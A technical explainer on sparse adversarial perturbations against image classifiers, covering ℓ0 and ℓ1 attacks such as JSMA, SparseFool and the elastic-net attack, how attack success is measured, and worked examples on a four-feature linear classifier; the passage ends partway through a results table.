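# Sparse adversarial perturbations: fooling a classifier by changing few input features

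## What a sparse adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, give a wrong answer. The alteration is usually slight, and a person would still name the right class. Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, each with co-authors, published the first examples for neural networks in separate papers in 2013.

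A sparse adversarial example changes only a few of the numbers that make up the input. In a photograph, that might mean changing twenty pixels to any colour and leaving the other thousand or fifty thousand as they were. Most research has looked at dense changes, where every pixel may change a little. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands dense changes might be substantially weaker against sparse ones, and that the available public benchmarks do not check for this. Sparse changes also suit inputs made of yes-or-no facts, where a feature can only flip. For such tasks, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* looking at the number of changes rather than the size of the largest one.

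### The classifier and the attacker

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. A greyscale pixel supplies one feature, its brightness, and a colour pixel supplies three, for red, green and blue. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. If a picture of a cat gets 7.0 for "cat", 5.5 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.5.

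The original input is $x_0$, and the perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to it. The adversarial example is $x = x_0 + \delta$. Every feature of $x$ must still lie between 0 and 1 for $x$ to be an image, a requirement called the box constraint. The support of $\delta$ is the set of features or pixels where $\delta$ is not zero.

The main tool for finding $\delta$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the margin changes when each feature alone changes. Training uses a similar gradient to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. If the derivative for some feature is −3, raising that feature by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.03. Raising it by 0.5 might lower the margin by 1.5 or by much less, or might even increase it, because a derivative describes only the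 immediate neighbourhood of the current input. Sparse attacks routinely face this problem because they change few features and so have to change each one a lot.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report targeted attacks in three versions that later papers copied. The average case picks the target class at random, the best case uses the wrong class that was easiest to reach for each image, and the worst case uses the hardest.

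Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker, like an ordinary user, sees only the label or confidence score the model returns (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume a white-box attacker, following the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

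### Four sizes of a perturbation

Perturbation size is commonly measured in four ways, which can give very different results. Two perturbations illustrate this, one that changes a single feature by 1 and another that changes 100 features by 0.01 each.

| Size | What it measures | 1 feature changed by 1 | 100 features changed by 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | number of changed features | 1 | 100 |
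| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | 1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 1 | 0.01 |

A perturbation that changes one feature by 1 has the same ℓ1 size as one that changes 100 features by 0.01 each. The single change is a hundred times smaller in ℓ0 and a hundred times larger in ℓ∞. It is also ten times larger in ℓ2, because squaring gives large changes more weight than small ones. On a screen with 256 brightness levels, the spread-out perturbation moves each of its features by two or three levels, while the single change turns a black pixel white. A change that large is possible only because the pixel started out black. The box constraint keeps every feature between 0 and 1, so a mid-grey feature at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5.

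Researchers usually call all four measures norms, but ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

### Counting features and counting pixels

A colour pixel that changes in all three channels counts as three changed features but one changed pixel. Published results use both counts and often call both "ℓ0". The saliency attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) counts each channel separately. Carlini and Wagner count pixels and doubt that the per-channel count describes a meaningful attacker, though they report both when they compare their attack with the saliency attack. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts features. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses a pixel budget k, the largest number of pixels an attack may change, and allows any value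 in each changed pixel.

The number of changed features doesn't determine the number of changed pixels. In a colour image, 24 changed features may lie in as few as 8 pixels or as many as 24, and a budget of k = 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed features. Directly comparing a feature count from one paper with a pixel count from another can therefore be off by a factor of three.

Three image collections supply most of the evidence:

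- MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 features, and here the two counts agree.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, each with 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features.
- ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes; at the common size of 224 by 224 an image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 features.

Some older ImageNet experiments, including Carlini and Wagner's, used a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels (89,401 in total), so the same number of changed pixels is a smaller share of the image.

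### Smallest change or fixed budget

Attackers set themselves two different tasks. One is to find the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that the classifier is wrong on } x_0+\delta \text{ and } x_0+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ is the ℓ0 size and $d$ the number of features. The other fixes k in advance and asks only for some perturbation of at most k pixels that makes the margin negative. Whether it uses all k pixels does not matter.

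Solving the smallest-change problem exactly, with changes counted in pixels, would also solve the fixed-budget problem for every k. Real attacks are not exact. If an attack succeeds by changing 14 pixels, then 14 are enough, but 13 might have been too. Scionis and colleagues note that the number of pixels an attack changes is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, so a model's measured robustness is an upper bound too. A model may score high because it is robust or because the attack was weak.

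An attack built for one task can do poorly at the other. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for nine CIFAR-10 models at k = 20. The models still classified 19% to 37% of images correctly under *σ-zero*'s smallest-change attack, but only 5% to 14% under Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), an ensemble built for fixed budgets. The difference in task is probably only part of the explanation, as sAA also uses more computation.

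### Scoring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, so it depends on which inputs are counted. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Cinà and colleagues attack whole test sets and count inputs that the model already gets wrong as successes at any budget, since they need a change of size zero. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 72 of those 90, the success rate is 80% by the first convention and 82% by the second. Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Here it is 18%, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

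For smallest-change attacks, papers have often reported the average size of the perturbations instead. That average can mislead because it usually covers only successful attacks, since a failed attack has no size to report. Carlini and Wagner compared several loss functions on MNIST. In the worst case, a loss built on softmax probabilities gave a mean ℓ2 size of 2.93, and the same loss built on logits gave 6.03. But the softmax loss succeeded on only 18% of images, presumably the easy ones, while the logit loss succeeded on all of them. The mean for the softmax loss even falls as the task gets harder, from 4.55 in the best case to 3.22 in the average case and 2.93 in the worst, while its success rate drops from 80% to 44% to 18%.

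*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) reports a more extreme case on ImageNet. The perturbations from a one-step gradient attack had a mean ℓ1 size of 61, far below the 232.2 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the one-step attack succeeded 1% of the time and Carlini and Wagner's succeeded 100% of the time.

There are two good ways to account for failed attacks when reporting perturbation size. Cinà and colleagues report the median size and count each failure as infinite, so failures raise the median. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) plots the probability of success against an upper limit on size. Carlini and colleagues recommend curves of this kind, with robust accuracy on the vertical axis and the budget on the horizontal one. The curves also help test the attack, because success must never fall as the budget grows and must eventually reach 100%, since an attacker who may change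 every pixel can replace the image with a picture of something else.

Researchers still tend to quote results at a single budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found them comparing attacks by incompatible criteria, some by success at a fixed budget and some by median perturbation size. The choice of budget can change how defended models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, measuring perturbations by ℓ2 size, 17 of 20 models on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places.

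### Adversarial training

Several of the models in these experiments have had adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples, gives them their correct labels and trains the network on them too. The protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training. At k = 20 on CIFAR-10, sAA left two networks trained against sparse changes with robust accuracies of 35.2% and 61.3%, compared with 5% to 14% for the nine models above, which were trained against dense changes. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to its training attack, and the network at 35.2% clearly did. The gradient attack used to train it, run alone, left 75% of the images unbroken, so testing with only that attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by a factor of two. Nearly all of the further drop to 35.2% came from a random search that uses no gradients.

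### From 2015 to 2026

Sparse attacks on deep networks began with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, which uses derivatives to pick the most useful features and changes them step by step. On MNIST it reached the chosen wrong class in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the features on average, about 32 out of 784. A year later, Carlini and Wagner started with a dense solution and repeatedly froze unimportant pixels until only a small set could still change. In 2017, the elastic-net attack (EAD) of Chen and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 sizes of the perturbation together. Around the same time, the one-pixel attack used evolutionary search without gradients. Yuan and colleagues report that it could push 70.97% of CIFAR-10 images into at least one wrong class.

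Later work split between the two tasks. For finding the smallest change, *σ-zero* replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues still gave it most of the computation in their ℓ0 ensembles. For attacks with a fixed pixel budget, the sAA ensemble became the standard test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* then introduced a single attack that beats sAA or comes within one point of it on 17 of 18 main settings.

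Undefended networks have almost no resistance by these measures. A CIFAR-10 network kept a robust accuracy of 0.1% at k = 10 (about 1% of the pixels), and an ImageNet network kept 2.6% at k = 50 (about 0.1% of the pixels). These attacks were untargeted, which makes them easier than JSMA's targeted attacks.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The attacker has to choose which features to change, called the support, as well as their new values. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels, and more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose fifty of ImageNet's 50,176. Cinà and colleagues note that finding a minimum-ℓ0 solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows.

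Gradient descent is the usual way to avoid a huge search, but the ℓ0 size has no useful gradient for it to follow. A feature adds 0 to the ℓ0 size if its change is exactly zero and 1 otherwise, so shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the size the same. The slope with respect to each feature's change is zero everywhere except at zero change, where it is undefined.

The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, so the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. If k = 1, for example, changing only pixel A or only pixel B is allowed, but the average of these two perturbations changes both pixels and exceeds the budget. Limits on the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm do give convex sets, and many standard optimisation methods depend on convexity.

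Chen and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 size of the perturbation, its total absolute change, instead of the number of features changed. Statisticians already used this method to pick a few relevant variables out of many. The ℓ1 size is convex, and it falls with every reduction in a feature's change, however slight. But the two perturbations in the table have the same ℓ1 size even though one changes a hundred times as many features as the other, so it is not obvious why limiting the total should produce sparse changes.

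## Why limiting the total change tends to leave most features untouched

An ℓ1 limit allows spread-out perturbations as well as sparse ones. If an attack under such a limit comes out sparse, that is because sparse perturbations lower the margin most for their size. The usual argument for this needs four things to be true:

- Close to the original input, the margin is nearly a linear function of the features, so each feature lowers it at its own fixed rate.
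- The set of perturbations within the limit has its corners on the axes, and at a corner only one feature changes.
- No other constraint, such as the box, cuts off the best corner.
- The attacker's algorithm ends up at that corner.

Only the statement about corners is always true. The others hold approximately at best, and when one fails, the attack usually changes more features.

With two features, an ℓ1 limit of ε means $|\delta_1| + |\delta_2| \le \varepsilon$, which describes a square rotated 45 degrees. With $d$ features, the shape has $2d$ corners, and at each corner only one feature changes, by the full ε. A linear function on this shape always reaches its lowest value at a corner. An ℓ2 limit gives a ball, which has no corners, and an ℓ∞ limit gives a cube, where every feature changes by the full ε at each corner.

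Under an ℓ1 limit, a unit of change uses the same share of the limit in every feature, however far that feature has already moved, so the attacker should put all the change into the feature that lowers the margin fastest. Under an ℓ2 limit, the share used grows with the square of the change. The first small change to any feature then uses almost none of the limit, so the attacker does better by changing every feature a little.

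### A classifier with four features

Take a linear classifier whose margin on $x_0$ is 2. Raising the four features by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_4$ lowers the margin by $4\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + \delta_3 + \delta_4$, so the weights are (4, 2, 1, 1). The attacker wants the smallest change that brings the margin down to zero (anything beyond that makes the classifier wrong). The answer depends on which size is to be small:

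| Size to minimise | Best change | Features changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | (0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09) | 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight, and the size of the change is the margin divided by that weight, 2/4 = 0.5. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes all four features equally, whatever their weights.

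The 2015 paper *Understanding Adversarial Training* describes the same pattern for a single gradient step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the step changes every feature by the same amount. Under an ℓ2 limit, it changes each feature in proportion to its derivative. Under an ℓ1 limit, it changes only the one or few features with the largest derivatives.

Ties between weights weaken the result. If the second feature also had weight 4, changing both features by 0.25 would give the same total change and the same shift in score as changing one of them by 0.5. The ℓ1 limit would then allow a sparse optimum but not require one. Exact ties are rare in a real network, but near-ties are presumably common, since neighbouring pixels often have similar effects on the output.

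### What the box does to the corner

Now suppose that the first feature starts at 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1. That rise lowers the margin by 0.8. The second feature lowers the margin at a rate of 2, so it must rise by 0.6 to remove the remaining 1.2. The smallest change that works is now (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0), which has an ℓ1 size of 0.8 and alters two features instead of one.

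An attacker who ignored the box would raise the first feature by 0.5, to 1.3. Clipping it back to 1 leaves a margin of 1.2, and the attack fails. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports this effect on an ImageNet network. An ℓ1 attack that ignored the box fooled the network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, about 19 pixels. Clipping the images to the valid range reduced the fooling rate to 13%. Clipping has little effect on dense attacks because each of their changes is small.

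Their remedy follows the steps of the example. It moves the feature with the largest weight until the input reaches the (linearised) decision boundary. If the feature reaches the limit of its allowed range first, the method goes on to the next feature. *GeoDA* (2020) uses a similar procedure for black-box attacks, but replaces the gradient with an estimate of the boundary's direction.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out in general which single step raises a loss fastest while staying within both the ℓ1 limit and the box, the range of values each feature can take. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier gets more wrong. Without the box, the best step would change one feature by the whole limit. That step is impossible on CIFAR-10, where a common limit is 12 and no feature can move by more than 1.

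Their solution is as follows. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss for feature $i$, and let $z_i$ be the feature's room in the useful direction: $1 - x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Sort the features by $|g_i|$, largest first, and let $m$ be the smallest number for which

$$z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m \ge \varepsilon.$$

The best step pushes the first $m-1$ features to the end of their range, changes feature $m$ by whatever amount remains under the limit, and leaves the rest unchanged.

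A second proposition gives the average of $m$ when the features of the input are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The rooms are then uniformly random too, so $m$ is the number of such random numbers one must add up to reach ε. For any ε up to $(d-1)/2$, the expected number of changed features is

$$\lfloor \varepsilon + 1 \rfloor + \sum_{m=\lfloor \varepsilon \rfloor + 2}^{d} \; \sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor \varepsilon \rfloor} (-1)^j \frac{(\varepsilon - j)^{m-1}}{j!\,(m-1-j)!}.$$

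For ε = 1 and large $d$, this comes to $e$, or about 2.72. For ε = 12, it is about 24.67 of 3,072 features, or 0.8%. A feature has room to change by one half on average, so using up a limit of ε takes about 2ε features, plus a little because the last feature usually doesn't need all of its room.

Croce and Hein also give a simpler lower bound, but print it in two versions. The proposition itself has $(\lfloor 3\varepsilon \rfloor + 1)/2$, while the sentence after it has −1 in place of +1. The proof in the appendix supports the plus sign. The expected value of $m$ is the sum, over $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, of the probability that $n$ rooms add up to less than ε. For ε = 12:

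- The terms for $n$ = 0 to 12 all equal 1, because twelve numbers below 1 cannot add up to more than 12.
- The twelve terms for $n$ = 13 to 24 are each at least one half, because a sum of $n$ rooms is as likely to fall below $n/2$ as above it.
- The proof drops the remaining terms.

That gives at least 13 + 6 = 19, and the rounded formula gives 18.5. With the minus sign it would give 17.5, which is still true but weaker than necessary. The slip makes no substantive difference because the exact value is well above either figure.

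The assumption of uniform random features matters more. In an image of pure black and white, each feature can move by either 0 or 1 in the chosen direction, so a limit of 12 on the total change alters exactly 12 features. If every feature is mid-grey, it alters 24. Real photographs probably fall in that region, though dependence between neighbouring pixels could move the average. Keeping each feature between 0 and 1 therefore turns a one-feature step into a step of a few dozen features at this limit. The change is still sparse, but only because 12 is small compared with the image's 3,072 features. A limit of 1,000 would change about 2,000 features, roughly two thirds of the image.

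### How far the linear picture reaches

Modas and colleagues replaced the decision boundary with a flat one because earlier work had found that boundaries curve only slightly near natural images. They expected one linear approximation to be enough, but it often did not carry the input across the boundary, because a sparse change can take the input out of the region where the boundary is flat. SparseFool therefore computes a new approximation from wherever the previous step ended, and repeats until the label changes. A setting controls how far beyond the estimated boundary each step aims. Aiming just at the boundary gives the sparsest changes but fools the network less often, while aiming further works faster but changes more pixels.

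Curvature, like the box constraint, can increase the number of features that change. Suppose that the first feature of the four-feature classifier lowers the margin at a rate of 4 only for its first 0.3 of change, and at a rate of 1 after that. The first 0.3 lowers the margin by 1.2. The second feature then lowers the margin faster than the first, at a rate of 2, so changing it by 0.4 gives the remaining 0.8. Two features change again, even without the box constraint.

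Finished attacks change more features than the single-step calculation gives. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) measured the effective support of successful perturbations, which is the squared ℓ1 size divided by the squared ℓ2 size. It equals $n$ when $n$ features change by equal amounts, and it never exceeds the number of changed features. For the strong attack ℓ1-APGD, which Croce and Hein built on the propositions above, the median effective support was 37.2 features on CIFAR-10 and 215.2 on ImageNet, with ℓ1 limits of at most 4 and 20. A single step on a uniformly random image would change about 9 and 41 features at those limits.

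So the finished perturbations are four or five times as spread out as the linear theory suggests, and possibly more by raw count. They are still sparse, at about 1.2% of the features on CIFAR-10 and 0.14% on ImageNet. The median largest change was 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on ImageNet, and a derivative may not be accurate over changes that large. The attack can also succeed with less concentrated perturbations, since versions with a low cap on each feature's change kept most of their success.

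### The optimiser matters as well as the norm

Following the theory exactly would mean changing one feature per step. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found such steps too sparse to work well. Their attack, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the features at each step, choosing those with the largest derivatives.

Croce and Hein varied the share of features changed at each step in attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models, with an ℓ1 limit of 12 and 100 steps. On one network, trained against ℓ2 changes, robust accuracy was 49.6% when each step changed 0.1% of the features (about 3), 35.1% at 1% (about 31) and 67.4% at 10% (about 307). Of the five shares they tried, 1% gave the strongest attack on 8 of the 12 models. Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts with steps that change a fifth of all features and makes the steps sparser as it runs.

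On the way to the optimum, these attacks pass through perturbations that change many features, and nothing forces them to finish at a corner of the ℓ1 ball, where few features change. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes ℓ1-limited perturbations as usually sparse, but not guaranteed to be. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) point to a case in which an ensemble of ℓ1 attacks found non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE had missed.

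Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested the link between norm and sparsity in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. The ℓp size of a perturbation is $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, so $p = 1$ gives the total change and $p = 2$ the Euclidean length. For values in between, the set of perturbations within a given size limit has slightly rounded corners. If the corners alone explained sparsity, perturbations should get steadily sparser as $p$ falls from 2 to 1.

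They attacked nine image classifiers (five convolutional networks and four transformers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. They tested a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each classifier, with values of $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01. To make the attacks comparable, they set the limit separately for each model, dataset and $p$, so that accuracy fell to one third of its original value.

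They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for wealth inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm. Both are high when a few features account for most of the change, even if the changes to the rest are not exactly zero.

Sparsity generally rose as $p$ fell, but not steadily. Both measures of sparsity peaked near $p$ = 1.3, and for adversarially trained models that peak was the highest point of the curve. Each curve was scaled to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so the averages show where sparsity peaked but not how much sparser those perturbations were. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness, meaning how gradually a perturbation varies across the image, was around 1.3 for the convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for the transformers.

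The algorithm changes along with the norm in this experiment. At $p = 1$ the attack was ℓ1-APGD. For every larger $p$ it was Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), which Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. AFW repeatedly finds the best perturbation for the linearised loss and moves part of the way towards it. Before the box cuts anything off, that perturbation changes feature $i$ in proportion to

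$$|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

The exponent is 1 at $p = 2$ and 100 at $p = 1.01$. A feature whose derivative is 10% below the largest one therefore gets 90% as much change at $p = 2$, and about 0.003% as much at $p = 1.01$. (Duhme and colleagues print the formula without the exponent, presumably a misprint, because the step would otherwise have the same shape for every $p$.)

If only the norm mattered, the two algorithms should give nearly the same perturbations, since 1.01 is so close to 1, but they did not. AFW at 1.01 changed fewer features than ℓ1-APGD for most models, with or without adversarial training. The paper's two descriptions of the Gini and Hoyer results conflict. One passage describes the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as noticeably less sparse, and a later one describes them as sparser on the same curves. If the later passage is right, which attack is sparser depends on the measure.

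A perturbation can be sparser than another by the Hoyer measure even though it changes more features. Suppose one perturbation changes 10 features by 0.5 and 990 others by 0.0001, while a second changes 100 features by 0.05. The second is ten times sparser by count, but the first is far sparser by the Hoyer measure because its effective support is about 10, compared with 100 for the second. A pixel budget limits the count, so the Gini and Hoyer results are of little use for predicting how well an ℓ1 attack would do under one.

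Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak at 1.3 mainly to the change of algorithm. That can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but it does not seem to explain a dip just below 1.3, because AFW produced every result from 1.01 upwards. AFW may optimise poorly when the exponent is very large, but the experiment does not separate that from an effect of the norm.

Their count of changed pixels is a more serious problem for the corner argument. With $p$ near 1, successful attacks changed a large share of the image on the vision transformers and almost all of it on adversarially trained models. A likely reason is that the attacks were matched in strength. A robust model needs a larger limit before its accuracy falls to a third, and with a larger limit the attack changes the best features as far as they can go and then has to change others.

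Attacks on robust models don't always make dense changes, though. Boreiko and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network with an ℓ1 limit of 400 and found that the changes were extremely sparse, with single pixels turned unnatural colours. They preferred $p = 1.5$ as a compromise. By the rule of 2ε, an attack with a limit of 400 needs about 800 features per step, or 0.5% of an ImageNet photograph.

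### Why a count limit picks different features

Zhong and colleagues call the set of perturbations within an ℓ1 limit the tightest convex hull of the set within a count limit, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it. This is the formal reason for using ℓ1 as a stand-in for ℓ0, but it holds only if the size of each change is also bounded. For example, if one feature may change, by at most 1 in either direction, the allowed perturbations form a cross along the axes, and the smallest convex set containing it is the ℓ1 ball of radius 1. Without that bound, the arms of the cross would be infinitely long and the smallest convex set would be the whole space.

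In an image, the valid range of pixel values limits how far each feature can change. Some features have more room than others, so the changes to single features form arms of unequal length. The smallest convex set containing these arms limits the sum of the fractions of room used, rather than the plain sum of changes.

Minimizing the total change can alter more features than necessary, as the four-feature classifier shows. If the first feature can still change by at most 0.2, and the second starts at 0 and can rise to 1, the ℓ1 optimum is still (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0), which changes two features. Raising only the second feature from 0 to 1 also lowers the margin by 2. This takes a larger total change, 1.0 instead of 0.8, but it changes only one feature, so it is better when the limit is on the number of features changed.

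Under an ℓ1 limit, features rank by rate alone, so the feature with rate 4 comes before the one with rate 2. Under a limit on the number of changed features, they rank by rate times room, because a changed feature counts once however far it moves. The products are 0.8 and 2, so the order reverses. Measuring each change as a fraction of the feature's room also gives this second ranking, and for a linear classifier it finds the smallest possible number of features to change. For a deep network it is only an approximation, because the rates change as the input changes.

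A limit on the number of changed features therefore gives the attacker no reason to stop a useful change halfway. Against a linear classifier, the attacker loses nothing by moving each chosen feature to the end of its range, and some attacks on deep networks search only among such extremes. CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), tries black and white for each greyscale pixel, and for each colour pixel it tries the eight colours in which every channel is either 0 or 1. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random search, draws new pixel values from the same eight colours.

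## The elastic-net attack: its objective and what its experiments found

The elastic-net attack (EAD) penalises both the ℓ1 size and the squared ℓ2 size of the change. When Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2017, the strongest attacks kept the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size small, and few researchers had tried ℓ1. For a targeted attack, EAD looks for the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_{x}\; c\,f(x,t) + \beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } x\in[0,1]^d,$$

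where $t$ is the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. The loss $f$ measures how far the network is from predicting it. With $Z_j(x)$ as the logit for class $j$,

$$f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

The cat picture scored 7.0 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog", so with "dog" as the target, $f$ starts at 1.5 and falls as the gap between the two logits narrows. The confidence κ sets how far "dog" must lead before $f$ stops falling. At κ = 0, $f$ is flat once the logits are equal, and from then on only the two penalties act, pulling the image back towards the original. At κ = 10, $f$ keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10. For an untargeted attack, the margin replaces the gap, so $f$ is the larger of the margin and −κ.

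The weight $c$ sets how much the loss matters relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the minimum lies close to the original image and the attack fails. The right value differs from image to image, so EAD finds it by binary search, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. Chen and colleagues started at 0.001 and ran nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, or 9,000 gradient computations per attack.

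### What the two penalties do together

Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005 for choosing among many variables in regression. An ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, known as the lasso, sets many of them to exactly zero. A squared ℓ2 penalty, known as ridge regression, shrinks them all but rarely removes any. The elastic net uses both penalties and can keep a whole group of highly correlated variables, where the lasso tends to keep one. EAD applies both penalties to the changes in the features.

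Setting β = 0 removes the ℓ1 term and leaves the objective of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, though the two attacks use different optimisers. They produced perturbations of similar size on MNIST, where EAD with β = 0 gave a mean ℓ1 size of 22.63 and a mean ℓ2 size of 1.953, against 22.46 and 1.972 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The four-feature classifier shows what happens as β grows. Its margin is 2 and its weights $w$ are (4, 2, 1, 1). Take an untargeted attack with κ = 0 and ignore the box. While the margin is positive, a little more change in feature $i$ lowers the loss term at the rate $c\,w_i$ and raises the penalties at the rate $\beta + 2\delta_i$. These balance at

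$$\delta_i = \max\{0,\; (c\,w_i - \beta)/2\}.$$

A feature therefore stays at its original value unless its weight exceeds β/c. For each β, there is a smallest $c$ that brings the margin down to zero:

| β | Smallest c | Best change | Features changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.18 | (0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09) | 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | (0.45, 0.10, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
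| 1 | 0.50 | (0.50, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As β rises, the ℓ1 size falls and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes rise. Any β above 1 gives the same sizes as the last row, with a larger $c$. For a given β, raising $c$ further doesn't move the minimum, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary. In a real attack, a large $c$ probably hurts, because it multiplies the classifier's gradient and makes the steps overshoot.

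The squared ℓ2 term can also make the perturbation less sparse. When two features tie for the largest weight, the ℓ1 penalty is the same whether the attack changes one or splits the change between both, but the squared ℓ2 penalty is lowest when the split is even. Keeping correlated variables together is useful in regression, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants to change few pixels.

### Choosing among successful examples

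An EAD run usually finds many images that the network assigns to the target class, but it returns only one. Chen and colleagues tested two rules for choosing it. The elastic-net rule takes the image with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, and the ℓ1 rule takes the one with the smallest $\|\delta\|_1$.

At the usual setting of β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is close to a plain ℓ2 rule. On MNIST its perturbations had a mean ℓ1 size of 17.4 and a mean ℓ2 size of 2.0, so the ℓ1 part of the sum was about 0.017 and the squared ℓ2 part about 4. The small ℓ1 penalty still has an effect because the solver shrinks every change by β at each step, whereas the standard method would first multiply β by the step size (0.01 at the start). This makes the penalty at least a hundred times as strong during the search as in the objective.

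Chen and colleagues varied β on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacking 1,000 correctly classified images from each. These are the mean sizes under the ℓ1 rule with randomly chosen target classes, where every setting succeeded on 100% of the images:

| β | MNIST ℓ1 | MNIST ℓ2 | MNIST ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 21.75 | 1.97 | 0.53 | 11.03 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
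| 0.0001 | 18.69 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 7.70 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 6.13 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 11.99 | 2.49 | 0.93 | 5.15 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 11.69 | 2.68 | 0.97 | 5.28 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 11.59 | 2.87 | 0.99 | 6.57 | 1.23 | 0.57 |

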